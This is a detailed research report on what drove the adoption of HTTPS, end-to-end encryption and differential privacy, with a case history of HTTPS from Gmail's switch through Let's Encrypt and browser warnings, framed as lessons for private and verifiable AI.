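# What drove the deployment of HTTPS, end-to-end encryption and differential privacy, and what it implies for private and verifiable AI

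## What the three technologies do, and how to tell what caused their adoption

Privacy technologies use encryption or mathematics to limit what others can learn from a person's data, so that protection does not rest on a promise alone. Researchers have invented many, but few are widely used (Balsa, Nissenbaum and Park, 2022, *Cryptography, Trust and Privacy*). Three exceptions now reach millions or billions of people. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a web browser and a website. End-to-end encryption prevents the company that carries a message from reading it. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that the published figures reveal little about any one person. NIST, the US standards agency, lists large technology companies and the Census Bureau among those that have used differential privacy successfully.

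How these three technologies came to be deployed matters to people who want similar protections for artificial intelligence. Some want private inference, in which a company runs an AI model on a user's request without being able to read the request or the reply. Others want verifiable AI, which would let an outsider check which model ran or where the chips are. Companies would have to accept some cost or loss of control to adopt either, as they did with the older technologies. Deployment can also be reversed. Instagram removed its end-to-end encrypted chats in May 2026, and in June the US Commerce Department banned statistical noise, which differential privacy relies on.

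### HTTPS

HTTP, the web's basic protocol, sends pages unencrypted, so anyone along the route, such as the owner of a café's wireless network or an internet provider, can read or change them. HTTPS sends the same messages over a connection encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS). *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) lists three protections that HTTPS provides: confidentiality (intermediaries cannot read the traffic), integrity (they cannot alter it) and server authentication (the browser is connected to the intended site).

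Encryption alone would not provide the last of these, since a browser can have an encrypted connection to an impostor. HTTPS therefore also uses a certificate, a file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust for this purpose, signs the file after the site's owner has shown control of the domain, which software can now check automatically. When a browser connects, the server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key. The certificate confirms only control of the domain, so a swindler can obtain a valid one for a domain they own.

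An attacker can still get around the system by compromising a certificate authority to obtain a rogue certificate, or by breaking into a user's computer and making the browser trust a false authority. But *Introduction to HTTPS*, a US government guide, points out that such attacks take substantial resources and need a chosen target, whereas anyone on the route can easily intercept plain HTTP in bulk.

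Even with HTTPS, an observer can see the internet addresses at both ends and the timing and size of the traffic. Usually the observer also sees the site's name, because one server may host many sites and needs the name to present the right certificate. Someone watching a visit to a clinic's website therefore learns which clinic, but not which page. *RFC 9849* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues), a standard published in March 2026, describes a way to encrypt the name as well, but cautions that address look-ups and server addresses can still reveal it. The *White House Announcement* of the 2015 federal HTTPS rule notes that HTTPS protects only the connection between two systems, and does not stop a service from exposing its users' information in normal operation.

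Every case also involves a default, which is what a system does when the user changes nothing. Felt and colleagues count a site as using HTTPS "by default" when it redirects visitors from plain HTTP to the encrypted version. For years, many sites offered HTTPS without redirecting, so it reached only the few visitors who typed the "https://" address.

### End-to-end encryption

A messaging service can use HTTPS on every connection and still read every message. The sender's phone encrypts the message and sends it to the company's server, which decrypts it, then encrypts it again before sending it to the recipient. Companies that store encrypted files can often read them too, because they keep the key. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the server passes along data it cannot read.

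The difference is who holds the keys, and customers cannot easily see that. In November 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against the video-calling company Zoom, which had advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" since at least 2016. The calls were encrypted, but according to the complaint, Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to its customers' meetings. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, Celi and colleagues, 2023), a draft submitted to the internet's standards body, tried to settle the term's meaning for engineers, but it expired.

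Apple's *iCloud data security overview* describes both arrangements in one product. Under the default setting, Apple holds the keys to a customer's backups, photos and notes, and can restore them if the customer forgets a password. Fifteen other categories of data, including health records and saved passwords, are end-to-end encrypted even under this setting. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, raises the number to 25. Customers who turn it on and then lose their devices, passcodes and recovery keys lose the data, because Apple has no key to it. Apple also encrypts stored messages end to end, but under the default setting a customer's iCloud backup includes a copy of the key to those messages, and Apple holds the key to the backup.

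Even a sound design leaves the user dependent on the operator. In the textbook model, two people install an encryption tool to protect themselves from a hostile service provider. In WhatsApp, as Balsa and colleagues point out, the provider writes the tool and could switch the encryption off or open a side channel with a software update. They argue that encryption still requires trust, but shifts it towards the wider community of experts who examine designs and code. Because the operator installs the technology that restrains it, any explanation of adoption has to include the operator's reasons for agreeing.

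### Differential privacy

Exact statistics can reveal private information about individuals. Suppose a town reports that 10 residents have a certain disease, and an acquaintance of Alice's knows that exactly nine of the other residents have it. The total reveals that Alice has it too. Removing names from the data would not prevent this, because the report contained no names.

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a revised version of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea, put a limit on this kind of leak. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one person, M a procedure that publishes a result with some randomness in it, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if

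P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so any result must be almost as likely without a given person's data as with it. The privacy-loss parameter ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be. At ε = 1 they may differ by a factor of at most 2.72, and at ε = 0.1 by at most 1.11. The definition does not set the value of ε, which Dwork and colleagues describe as "a parameter chosen by policy".

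For a simple count, the standard method is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, using a scale of 1/ε. One person can change a count by at most 1, and noise of this scale is just enough to blur a change of that size. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. Applied to the town's count of 10:

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | about 1.4 | about 14 |
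| Range that holds 95% of published results | 7 to 13 | −20 to 40 |
| Chance of a published result below zero | about 1 in 44,000 | about 18% |
| Highest certainty about Alice, for someone who began at 50% | 73% | 52% |

At ε = 0.1, the figure is close to useless for a group of 10. The noise does not grow with the count, so the loss of accuracy falls on small places and small groups, while an error of 14 in a count of a million would be negligible.

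Dwork and colleagues explain that differential privacy ensures a study's conclusions would have been much the same had any one person stayed out of it. It does not prevent those conclusions from revealing something about that person. If a study finds that smoking goes with lung disease, anyone who knows that Alice smokes will conclude that she is at higher risk, whether or not she took part. Privacy losses also add up, so two releases from the same data, each at ε = 1, together permit a loss of 2. An agency that publishes many tables has to divide a fixed total among them, and people who care about different tables will disagree about the division.

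It also matters who adds the noise. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes a central model, in which a trusted body collects the true data and adds noise to its results, from a local model, in which each person's device randomises the answer before sending it. A third, distributed model also exists. In the simplest local scheme at ε = 1, each person gives the true yes-or-no answer with a probability of 73% and the opposite answer otherwise. The collector never learns any individual's true answer, but the estimated total is less accurate. With a million respondents, it has a standard deviation of about 960, compared with 1.4 in the central model.

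### Who decides, who pays and who benefits

A website's owner decides whether to use HTTPS and does the work of moving to it, while much of the privacy goes to visitors. The owner also benefits, because according to *Introduction to HTTPS*, Google has slightly favoured HTTPS sites in its search rankings since August 2014, and browsers support HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, only over encrypted connections. But a site that moves to HTTPS may no longer get credit for the visitors it sends to plain HTTP sites, because browsers stop passing on where those visitors came from.

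The operator of a service decides whether to adopt end-to-end encryption. If it does, it can no longer use message content for advertising or moderation, or hand that content to the police. Users gain confidentiality but, as with Apple's optional setting, may risk losing their data for good. The operator also benefits, because thieves and courts cannot take message content from its servers if the operator itself cannot read it.

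The holder of the data decides whether to use differential privacy and sets ε. When a statistical agency uses the central model, the people in the data benefit, mostly without knowing it, and the users of the statistics get less accurate figures. A software company that collects usage data in the local model uses the statistics itself, so it bears the loss of accuracy, but it may be able to collect information that it otherwise would not dare to.

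The adoption of HTTPS is the easiest of the three to explain, because HTTPS protects both a site and its visitors from outsiders. End-to-end encryption and local differential privacy limit what the organisation that deploys them can learn about its users. *Privacy Engineering From Principles to Practice* (2024) notes that organisations often have little reason to protect privacy beyond what the law requires, since doing so almost always raises their costs.

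### Eight possible causes

*Privacy Engineering From Principles to Practice* names three ways to change this: more demand from users, stricter and enforced obligations, and easier technology. It presents the last as the most promising. Explaining the cases requires a more detailed list that includes gatekeepers, meaning companies with a product, such as a browser or an app store, that others must pass through.

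| Possible cause | How it would work | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | The technology becomes cheap or free | Growth mainly among those whom the price had kept out |
| Defaults | A supplier turns protection on for everyone | A jump at the switch, and low use where the same feature is optional |
| Gatekeeper pressure | A browser, app store or chipmaker imposes conditions | Movement around the gatekeeper's deadlines, and little beyond its reach |
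| Law and procurement | A government requires the technology, or buys nothing without it | Organisations under the rule move before similar ones outside it |
| Attacks and scandals | An event makes a hidden risk visible | Decisions soon after the event, above all at the firms it exposed |
| Advocacy | Campaigners and engineers press for change | Their targets move before similar firms that they left alone |
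| Competition | A rival offers the protection first | Firms follow the rival, and firms without rivals do not |
| The operator's own interest | The technology also saves money, adds speed or limits liability | Adoption where the gain is largest, and retreat when the gain disappears |

Defaults explain very well why users end up with protection. Balsa and colleagues cite several studies in which people used encrypted messaging because it came with the app, without understanding it. But unlike the other explanations, a default is a decision somebody had to make, and that decision also needs explaining.

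### Telling the causes apart

Timing can rule out some explanations. Chrome and Firefox began warning users about entering passwords on plain HTTP pages in early 2017, so the warnings themselves cannot explain growth in 2016, although site owners who knew they were coming may have acted early. But timing alone rarely identifies the cause, because several possible causes tend to appear together. Within about three years, Google changed its search ranking, the White House ordered federal sites to use HTTPS, the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt grew to more than 20 million active certificates, and browsers introduced the warnings. Felt and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms for the growth among smaller sites, and public demand and new HTTPS-only features for the growth among large ones. Their opinion is informed by work on the problem, but they had no comparison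 group, and the dates also fit several other promotion efforts they list.

How adoption is measured also affects which causes seem important. In February 2017 most desktop browsing ran over HTTPS, but only 10% of the roughly one million sites that Felt and colleagues scanned used it by default. Anything that led only a few giant sites to switch would greatly increase the share of browsing over HTTPS but barely change the share of sites that use it by default.

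A comparison group is better evidence. Japan and South Korea had the same free certificates and browsers as the United States. Yet in Chrome on Windows, HTTPS accounted for 36% of page loads in Japan and 29% in South Korea, against 63% in the United States. Something besides price and browser policy must have affected adoption, but Felt and colleagues could not say whether it was culture, old infrastructure or law. Comparisons within one company hold even more factors constant. Apple has the same engineers, customers and public reputation when it handles health records as when it handles photos, but of the two it encrypts only health records end to end by default. Apple doesn't offer end-to-end encryption for mail, either by default or as an option, because mail has to work with everyone else's systems.

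The most useful cases may be those where a force was present but adoption still failed. Free software for encrypting email has existed for decades, but a well-known 1999 study found that ordinary people could not use it. Balsa and colleagues note that complaints about surveillance now appear regularly in the news, yet few users have adopted such tools on their own. Laws that require "privacy by design" usually don't name a particular technology, and they have not made these technologies common. These failures show that a force was not enough by itself, but they don't show whether it was necessary or whether it would have worked in combination with another. Answering those questions requires looking at what else had changed where adoption did take off.

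## Attacks, surveillance news and competition move the largest websites to HTTPS, 2008–2014

Netscape created HTTPS in 1994 for its web browser, and for more than a decade few sites used it for anything except payments and passwords. Webmail services and social networks typically encrypted at most the login page and sent everything after it unencrypted. Between 2008 and 2014, the largest of these services switched to HTTPS for their entire sites. The dates only partly support the common explanation that they did so because of hacking from China and Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency (NSA).

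### Why sites left most pages unencrypted

Price was an early obstacle. In 1995 Netscape charged $1,495 for a web server and $5,000 for one that could encrypt, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of HTTPS adoption*. Sites also had to buy certificates, and *The Cost of the "S" in HTTPS* (Naylor, Finamore and colleagues, 2014) reports that these still cost up to $1,999 a year.

Encryption also took computing power. A server must do a slow public-key calculation to agree on keys with each new visitor, and some shops bought special hardware for it. Coarfa, Druschel and Wallach (2006), in *Performance Analysis of TLS Web Servers*, found that this hardware helped online shops, but that a site encrypting every request might do better to buy a faster processor. Agreeing on keys also requires extra messages before a page can load. The Brad Ideas blog post *The overengineering and non-deployment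 of SSL/TLS* estimated that these messages double or triple the network resources a short request uses.

A site with advertisements could not switch to HTTPS on its own, because browsers block the unencrypted parts of an HTTPS page or warn the user about them. The publisher had to wait until its advertising networks supported HTTPS, as well as any content delivery network it used, a company that serves images and pages from computers near the reader. Cloudflare, one of these companies, turned on HTTPS for all its customers only in September 2014.

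These costs don't fully explain why wealthy companies left email unencrypted. Soghoian (2010), in *Caught in the Cloud*, called it a market failure, because providers saved money by leaving out a technology that banks already used, and customers who did not know about the risk could not demand better. Google's products fit his argument. By 2009 it encrypted its health records, its telephone service, and AdWords and AdSense, its services for advertisers and publishers, by default, but Gmail users had to find a setting to turn encryption on. Google clearly knew how to encrypt its services, though this doesn't prove that encrypting Gmail would have been cheap, since the advertising products presumably had far fewer users.

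### Gmail, January 2010

Gmail had worked over HTTPS since its launch in 2004 for anyone who typed "https://", and in July 2008 Google added a setting to always use it. On 16 June 2009, The Register's *Google cloud told to encrypt itself* reported that 37 researchers had written to Google's chief executive asking for encryption by default. Soghoian organised the letter. He said in *Google's E-Mail, Cloud Security Criticized* that he chose Google because it was the best of the large providers, and he hoped that others would follow. Hotmail, Yahoo Mail and Facebook did not offer HTTPS as an option at the time.

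Google replied that it would test HTTPS on a small group of Gmail users and intended to extend it, ideally to everyone, unless HTTPS made the service worse. The company's stated concern was speed. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Google also said that processing costs would not stop it.

Google made HTTPS the default for Gmail on 12 January 2010. On the same day it revealed its new policy on China, after repeated attempts to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Softpedia considered the timing more than a coincidence, and New America's *Case Study #1* states that Chinese attacks prompted the change. Google's announcement, *Default https access for Gmail* (Schillace, 2010), did not mention China. It said that Google had studied the trade-off between security and speed "over the last few months", and gave public Wi-Fi as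 an example of the danger.

The attacks may well have determined the date, but they don't explain the decision well. Google had announced the trial and its likely outcome seven months earlier, and HTTPS would not stop an intruder who had stolen a password.

The switch required no additional machines or special hardware, Google engineer Adam Langley reported that June in *Overclocking SSL* (2010), whose title uses the older name for TLS. On the servers that handled Gmail's connections, encryption accounted for less than 1% of processor load, less than 10 kilobytes of memory per connection and less than 2% of network overhead. Google's own engineering helped keep these figures low. For example, a change to a widely used encryption library cut its memory use per connection from about 50 kilobytes to 5. The company F5 disputed Langley's claims about the computing resources encryption required.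 In *Still not computationally expensive* (2011), he replied that some of F5's assertions were plainly wrong and pointed out that the company sold encryption hardware.

### Firesheep, October 2010

Other sites now had evidence that they could afford HTTPS, but they had little reason to hurry until 24 October 2010. That day, the software developer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that let anyone in a café take over a stranger's account. In *Firesheep*, Butler (2010) explained the weakness the add-on exploited.

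When a user logs in, the site checks the password and sends back a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request to keep the user logged in. Many sites encrypted the password but not the pages that followed, so on an open Wi-Fi network any laptop within range could receive the unencrypted cookie. Firesheep listened for cookies from a list of well-known sites and displayed each victim's name and photograph in a sidebar. When the attacker double-clicked one, the attacker's browser began sending the copied cookie. The site then treated the attacker as the victim, even if it had encrypted the login page, because the attack didn't require the password.

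People had discussed the attack since at least 2003, according to a researcher at the security firm McAfee quoted by Krebs on Security (2010). Firesheep made it easy and visible, and Butler aimed to push websites into fixing it. People had downloaded the tool 919,997 times by 9 December, according to *Firesheep: Intentions, Responses, and What's Next* (Butler and Gallagher, 2010). Senator Chuck Schumer demonstrated Firesheep at his local coffee shop.

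GitHub, a site for sharing software code, responded explicitly to Firesheep within ten days. It had reserved full encryption for paying customers, and on 3 November it gave HTTPS to everyone. Hotmail added an HTTPS option on 9 November, Facebook in January 2011 and Twitter in March. The evidence that Firesheep prompted these three is mainly their timing, and Hotmail's option came so soon that Microsoft had probably begun work on it before Firesheep appeared.

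### From option to default at Facebook

Offering HTTPS as an option was much easier than making it the default. Facebook took 22 months to move from the option to the default in North America, and its *Secure browsing by default* (2013) describes the work involved. Games and other applications from outside developers ran inside Facebook's pages, so every developer needed a certificate. Facebook gave them 150 days to get one and upgrade.

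HTTPS also caused longer delays for users far from Facebook's servers, because setting up an encrypted connection could take two extra round trips. This added about 40 milliseconds for a user in Vancouver, near Facebook's Oregon data centre, but could add 600 in Jakarta. To reduce the delay, Facebook placed equipment closer to its users and, where it could, reused earlier keys, which saved one of the two trips. Some older phones could not handle HTTPS properly, so Facebook left them on plain HTTP.

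About 35% of Facebook users had turned on the HTTPS option before the company began making it the default. That is a high share for a security setting, but it left most users unprotected. Facebook began the change in North America in November 2012 and, by 31 July 2013, had extended it to everyone whose device supported HTTPS.

### The Snowden disclosures, June 2013 to March 2014

The first stories from Snowden's documents appeared in June 2013 and concerned PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained users' data from American companies under legal authority. HTTPS does not protect against demands made to the company itself.

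Later stories concerned interception, which encryption can hinder. On 14 October the Washington Post reported that the NSA was collecting email address books in bulk. In one day in 2012 it took 444,743 from Yahoo, 105,068 from Hotmail, 82,857 from Facebook and 33,697 from Gmail, according to the extract in Statewatch's *USA-NSA DATA SURVEILLANCE*. Yahoo's count was 13 times Gmail's, though the counts are not adjusted for the number of users. Ashkan Soltani, a security researcher who co-wrote the story, thought the gap made sense because Yahoo did not yet encrypt webmail by default.

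On 30 October the Post revealed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were tapping the private cables that Google and Yahoo used to copy users' data between data centres. The companies had believed these cables were safe. HTTPS could not have prevented the tapping, because it protected data only between the user and Google, and the data travelled unencrypted inside Google's network. An NSA drawing had a smiley face at the point where Google removed the encryption. The agencies filtered the copied traffic for what they wanted and, in one 30-day period, sent 181,280,466 records to NSA headquarters, according to the reprint in The Tico Times, *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide* (2013).

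In 2012 Google had already approved a plan to encrypt the links, and it sped the plan up in June 2013. Portland Press Herald's *Google considers encryption arms race against snooping* (2013) reported this weeks before the tap became public. In March 2014 Google announced that it now encrypted Gmail messages as they moved between its servers, which it called a "top priority after last summer's revelations" (Alabama Public Radio, 2014). It also removed the option to use Gmail without HTTPS.

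Yahoo had announced no such plan when the story appeared, but on 18 November it promised to encrypt its links by the end of March. Stamos, its new security chief, confirmed in *Status Update* that it had met the deadline. Yahoo had also told the Post in October that HTTPS would become the default for Yahoo Mail on 8 January 2014. Engadget's *NSA collecting email and messaging contacts worldwide, Yahoo moves to encrypt webmail* (2013) noted that Yahoo did not officially connect this change to the NSA, but Soltani (2014), in *Security at the Mercy of Advertising*, called it a direct response to his story. Soltani is probably right, since Yahoo gave the date to the newspaper that was exposing it.

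### How much of the shift Snowden explains

The dates, most of them from Timelines Wiki, do not support New America's claim that the loss of confidence after Snowden "forced all of Google's competitors to follow suit".

| Service | HTTPS by default | Relative to June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | January 2010 | 41 months before |
| GitHub | November 2010 | 31 months before |
| Google Search, signed-in users on the US site | October 2011 | 20 months before |
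| Twitter, signed-in users | February 2012 | 16 months before |
| Outlook.com, formerly Hotmail | July 2012 | 11 months before |
| Facebook, North America | November 2012 | 7 months before |
| Facebook, all users | July 2013 | 1 month after |
| Google Search, all users | September 2013 | 3 months after |
| Yahoo Mail | January 2014 | 7 months after |

Naylor and colleagues followed the connections of about 25,000 home customers of a large European internet provider from April 2012 to September 2014. The share of web connections that used HTTPS more than doubled in two years, to 44.3%. They attribute a sharp jump in April 2013, two months before the first Snowden story, to Facebook's switch to HTTPS by default.

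Snowden's disclosures did have a large effect on the encryption of links between data centres and on Yahoo, the slowest of the big webmail providers to adopt HTTPS by default. They gave American cloud companies a commercial reason to act, because customers might leave for foreign rivals, and MIT Technology Review describes the companies spending heavily to reassure those customers. Competition at home had been a weaker influence. It may have helped persuade Microsoft to adopt HTTPS, but Yahoo competed with an encrypted Gmail for almost four years before it made encryption its own default.

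### What advocates did

EFF first focused on protecting users. In June 2010, four months before Firesheep, it launched HTTPS Everywhere with the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing. This Firefox add-on switched the browser to the encrypted version of a site. It protected only the people who installed it, and only on sites that offered HTTPS.

In November 2013, within weeks of the story about the data-centre taps, EFF (2013) published a scorecard grading 18 providers on five practices: encrypting data-centre links, supporting HTTPS, telling browsers to refuse plain HTTP, encrypting mail sent to other providers, and using temporary keys so that a stolen key would not decrypt traffic recorded earlier. Dropbox, Google, SpiderOak and Sonic.net received full marks.

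A year later Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo had joined them. Companies seem to have cared about their grades. According to the log of changes in EFF's *Encrypt The Web Report*, Facebook and Tumblr sent in further information the same month, and Microsoft wrote twice in December with new plans. EFF gave credit for concrete plans as well as finished work, so a company could improve its score by making a public commitment. The scorecard came too soon after the NSA stories for anyone to separate their effects. But it did not influence every company, and EFF still could not determine whether AT&T, Comcast and Verizon supported HTTPS or encrypted their data-centre links.

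### Who still paid in 2014

Google's figures covered its own servers, while Naylor and colleagues measured how HTTPS affected users' page loading times and phone batteries. They loaded each of the 500 most popular sites 20 times over HTTP and 20 times over HTTPS. They cleared the browser's stored files between loads, so the results describe a first visit, and regular visitors would usually wait less. On a 3G mobile connection, HTTPS added more than half a second for about 90% of sites, and at least 1.2 seconds for a quarter. On fibre it added more than half a second for 40%. The encryption itself had almost no effect on a phone's battery.

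Network operators also lost the ability to store copies of pages or compress them once the pages were encrypted. One mobile operator's cache saved 2 terabytes of data a day across 3 million subscribers, which is useful to the operator but less than a megabyte each. Filters that block individual web addresses also stop working under HTTPS. Providers can still block whole domains, but the Internet Watch Foundation, whose blacklist some of them use, said that only 5% of its entries were whole domains.

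HTTPS also remained expensive for the owners of some large sites. Netflix found that HTTPS could reduce the capacity of its video servers by up to 50%. Watson (2014), a Netflix engineer, argued that new standards alone could not succeed against such costs. By April 2015, Netflix had improved its software enough to go ahead with HTTPS, though it still called the cost significant, according to Techdirt's *Netflix Moving To Encrypted Streams* (2015).

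Publishers could not move to HTTPS just by improving the software on their own servers, because most of the popular advertising networks could not deliver advertisements over it. When Yahoo announced its progress in April 2014, Yahoo News, Sports and Finance still used plain HTTP unless a visitor typed "https". Yahoo said it had to work with advertisers before it could change the default. Soltani would not have been surprised if that took another five years.

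## Free certificates and browser warnings bring HTTPS to the rest of the web, 2014–2026

By the end of 2014, the biggest email and social networking services encrypted their entire sites, but most other websites did not. Chrome loaded 30–45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). One common explanation is that certificates became free and easy to install. Another is that Google and the browser makers put sites that used plain HTTP at a disadvantage. The two changes overlapped, so it takes some work to separate the evidence for each.

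### How Let's Encrypt issues a certificate

In mid-2015 the five largest sellers of certificates charged an average of $178 a year to cover one domain, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), an account by the people who built the free service of that name. The authority StartCom had already offered free certificates to non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to cancel them. This became a problem in 2014, when the Heartbleed bug forced many sites to replace their certificates.

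Besides paying for a certificate, an administrator had to generate a key, prove control of the domain by hand, wait for the authority's reply and edit the server's settings. Installation alone often took more than an hour, and administrators had to repeat the whole process every year or so. Owners let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse.

In 2012 a group at the University of Michigan and EFF and another at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began working separately on an automated certificate authority. They joined forces in May 2013 and founded a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group, to run it. The first Snowden story appeared a month later, so the disclosures did not prompt the project, though they may have made sponsors easier to find. The authority, Let's Encrypt, opened to the public on 3 December 2015.

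Software on the website's server does the work that the administrator used to do. It talks to Let's Encrypt through a protocol called ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment):

1. The software registers an account by sending Let's Encrypt a public key.
2. It orders a certificate and lists the domain names to cover.
3. Let's Encrypt sends back a random token and a choice of challenges, which are ways to prove control of the domain.
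4. For the most common challenge, the software puts a file containing the token at a set address on the website.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. Normally only someone who controls the site could have put it there.
6. The software sends a signing request with the key that the site will use, and Let's Encrypt returns a signed certificate.

The owner can instead put the token in the domain's entry in the internet's address system, or have the server present it while setting up an encrypted connection. In the 90 days before 22 September 2019, applicants completed 266 million challenges, 86% of them with the file method.

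The software renews a certificate by ordering a new one. Let's Encrypt certificates last 90 days, partly to push site owners to automate renewal, since few people want to do it by hand every quarter. Automation also protects owners from forgetting to renew.

An attacker who can redirect traffic between Let's Encrypt and the site can answer the challenge and obtain a false certificate. By 2019 Let's Encrypt was experimenting with checks from several networks at once, which make this attack harder but still possible.

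### Who paid for free certificates

Akamai, Cisco, EFF and Mozilla made the first financial commitments in late 2014. Running the authority cost about $3.0 million in 2018, not counting donated services, or about two cents for each domain name it covered at the start of 2019. Corporate sponsors supplied 83% of that year's funding, grants and large gifts 14%, and individuals 3%. Aas and colleagues argue that free certificates and automation depend on each other, because an authority cannot afford to give away millions of certificates if staff must check each one, and a hosting company cannot easily automate a purchase for every customer.

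Let's Encrypt also needed browsers to accept its certificates. In October 2014, IdenTrust, an established authority, agreed to vouch for Let's Encrypt, so Let's Encrypt's certificates worked in nearly every browser from the first day. A new authority can apply to browser makers directly, but the update that adds it to their trusted lists may take years to reach most devices. Buying an established authority's trusted key would have cost an estimated $1–8 million.

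DANE, a rival scheme published in 2012, shows why this mattered. It would also have been free, and would have let domain owners publish their keys in the internet's address system. But browsers and websites each had no reason to adopt it until the other did. By 2019, no major browser supported it and almost no servers used it.

### Hosting companies switch HTTPS on for their customers

Most owners of small websites rent space from a hosting company, which controls whether the site can use HTTPS. Before Let's Encrypt, many hosts either did not offer HTTPS or asked customers to upload their own certificates.

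By 2019, about 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services, including Squarespace, OVH and WordPress.com. Several gave every customer a certificate automatically. A few such decisions accounted for much of the growth in the first year. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński et al., 2016) matched a year of Let's Encrypt certificates to the companies that hosted the sites. By September 2016, three companies accounted for 47% of the domains: Automattic, which runs WordPress.com (22%), OVH (19%) and the online shop provider Shopify (6%). About 98% of the domains were outside the million most popular. Of the domains at hosting companies, over 90% shared a server with other customers' sites, which is the cheapest kind of hosting and the one where encryption had seemed least likely.

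By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. The certificate count includes renewals, so it overstates the number of sites. There were then 155 million names with a current certificate, and Let's Encrypt had more current certificates than all other authorities combined. About half of the names got theirs through cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies give their customers. Companies that set up HTTPS for every customer accounted for about a third of the names, so for many of the others, the owner or host chose to set it up.

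Cloudflare switched its customers to HTTPS more than a year before Let's Encrypt opened, and mostly used other certificate authorities. In January 2019, only 31,000 of the 13.2 million domain names on its servers had a Let's Encrypt certificate. HTTPS through Cloudflare also protects less than it may seem to, because Cloudflare decrypts visitors' traffic on its own computers and the site's owner has to secure the connection from there to the site's server separately.

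Let's Encrypt mattered much less to popular sites. Its certificates protected only 3.7% of the new encrypted connections that users of Firefox's test version made in September 2019. Of the sites that had stayed in the top million since 2015 and now used Let's Encrypt, 75% had previously had a certificate from another authority. The free certificate saved these sites money or trouble but did not bring them to HTTPS.

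### Google, the browsers and the US government add pressure

In August 2014, Google began favoring HTTPS sites in its search rankings. It called the preference "a very lightweight signal" and said it affected fewer than 1% of searches. Site owners worried about their rankings may have overestimated the effect, which would have encouraged them to adopt HTTPS just as a stronger signal would have.

Browser makers then began reserving new features for HTTPS. Besides HTTP/2, these included service workers, which let a website work offline and send notifications. Felt and colleagues think the largest sites wanted to use service workers. In April 2016, Chrome went further and restricted an existing feature when it stopped letting HTTP sites access a visitor's location.

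In June 2015 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-15-13, which ordered US federal agencies to make all their public websites HTTPS-only by the end of 2016. A public website called Pulse tracked their progress. Not all agencies met the deadline, and in October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued a directive that gave them 120 days to finish and required stricter settings. A government can speed up adoption on its own sites by ordering it, but the memorandum covered too few sites to account for much of the growth of HTTPS elsewhere.

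In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning users about HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 Chrome labelled every HTTP page "Not secure". Research has found that users often overlook such labels, but the labels can still influence site owners. A shopkeeper who sees "Not secure" beside the shop's name has a reason to call the hosting company.

### HTTPS by page and by site

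Felt and colleagues, most of whom worked on Chrome or Firefox, measured HTTPS adoption by counting page loads in the two browsers, including billions in Chrome. They also scanned lists of websites to see which accepted HTTPS and which redirected visitors to it.

Even the page counts depend on how people browse and what counts as a page load. Suppose two people search for cats and read the same nine HTTP pages from the results. One opens each page in a new tab, so only the search, one of ten page loads, uses HTTPS. The other presses "back" after each page and reloads the search results, so about half of the page loads use HTTPS. Sites such as Facebook also change what is on the screen without loading a new page. Counting those changes raised HTTPS's share in the United States from 63% to 77% in Chrome on Windows in February 2017.

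By either count, most browsing there used HTTPS even though few sites used it by default, because people spend so much time on a few large sites. The scans found that HTTPS worked, whether or not it was the default, on 87% of the 100 most popular sites, 60% of the top 10,000 and 40% of the top million. Ten months earlier, it had worked on 30% of the top million, and the share of those sites using it by default had since doubled from 5% to about 10%.

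Large sites were also adopting HTTPS quickly. Among 100 leading non-Google sites, the share using HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. Free certificates are a poor explanation for this, since sites of that size could always afford a certificate and none in the global top 100 used Let's Encrypt until 2019.

### Did the growth follow the price or the warnings?

Aas and colleagues published figures that allow a rough test. They followed about 141,000 domains that were among the million most popular in all five of their snapshots.

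| Snapshot | Domains without HTTPS | Domains using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | Not yet open |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

In the first 13 months after Let's Encrypt opened, the number of domains without HTTPS fell by 14%. In the next 11 months, just after the password warnings began, it fell by 38%. It fell by another 32% in the year when Chrome labelled all HTTP pages. If price had been the main obstacle for these sites, the drop in the first 13 months would probably have been larger.

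The dates favour browser warnings over free certificates as the explanation, but not decisively. Hosting companies were still adding automatic HTTPS during 2017, and site owners had known about the password warnings since September 2016. These domains are also older and more popular than most, so their owners were probably less sensitive to price than the owners of small amateur sites.

### Which small sites adopted HTTPS

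Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, scanned the million most popular sites on 31 August 2017 and compared the top 10,000 with the other 990,000, which they call the long tail. HTTPS worked on 60% of the top 10,000 and 45% of the long tail. They then tested which attributes of a site were associated with HTTPS.

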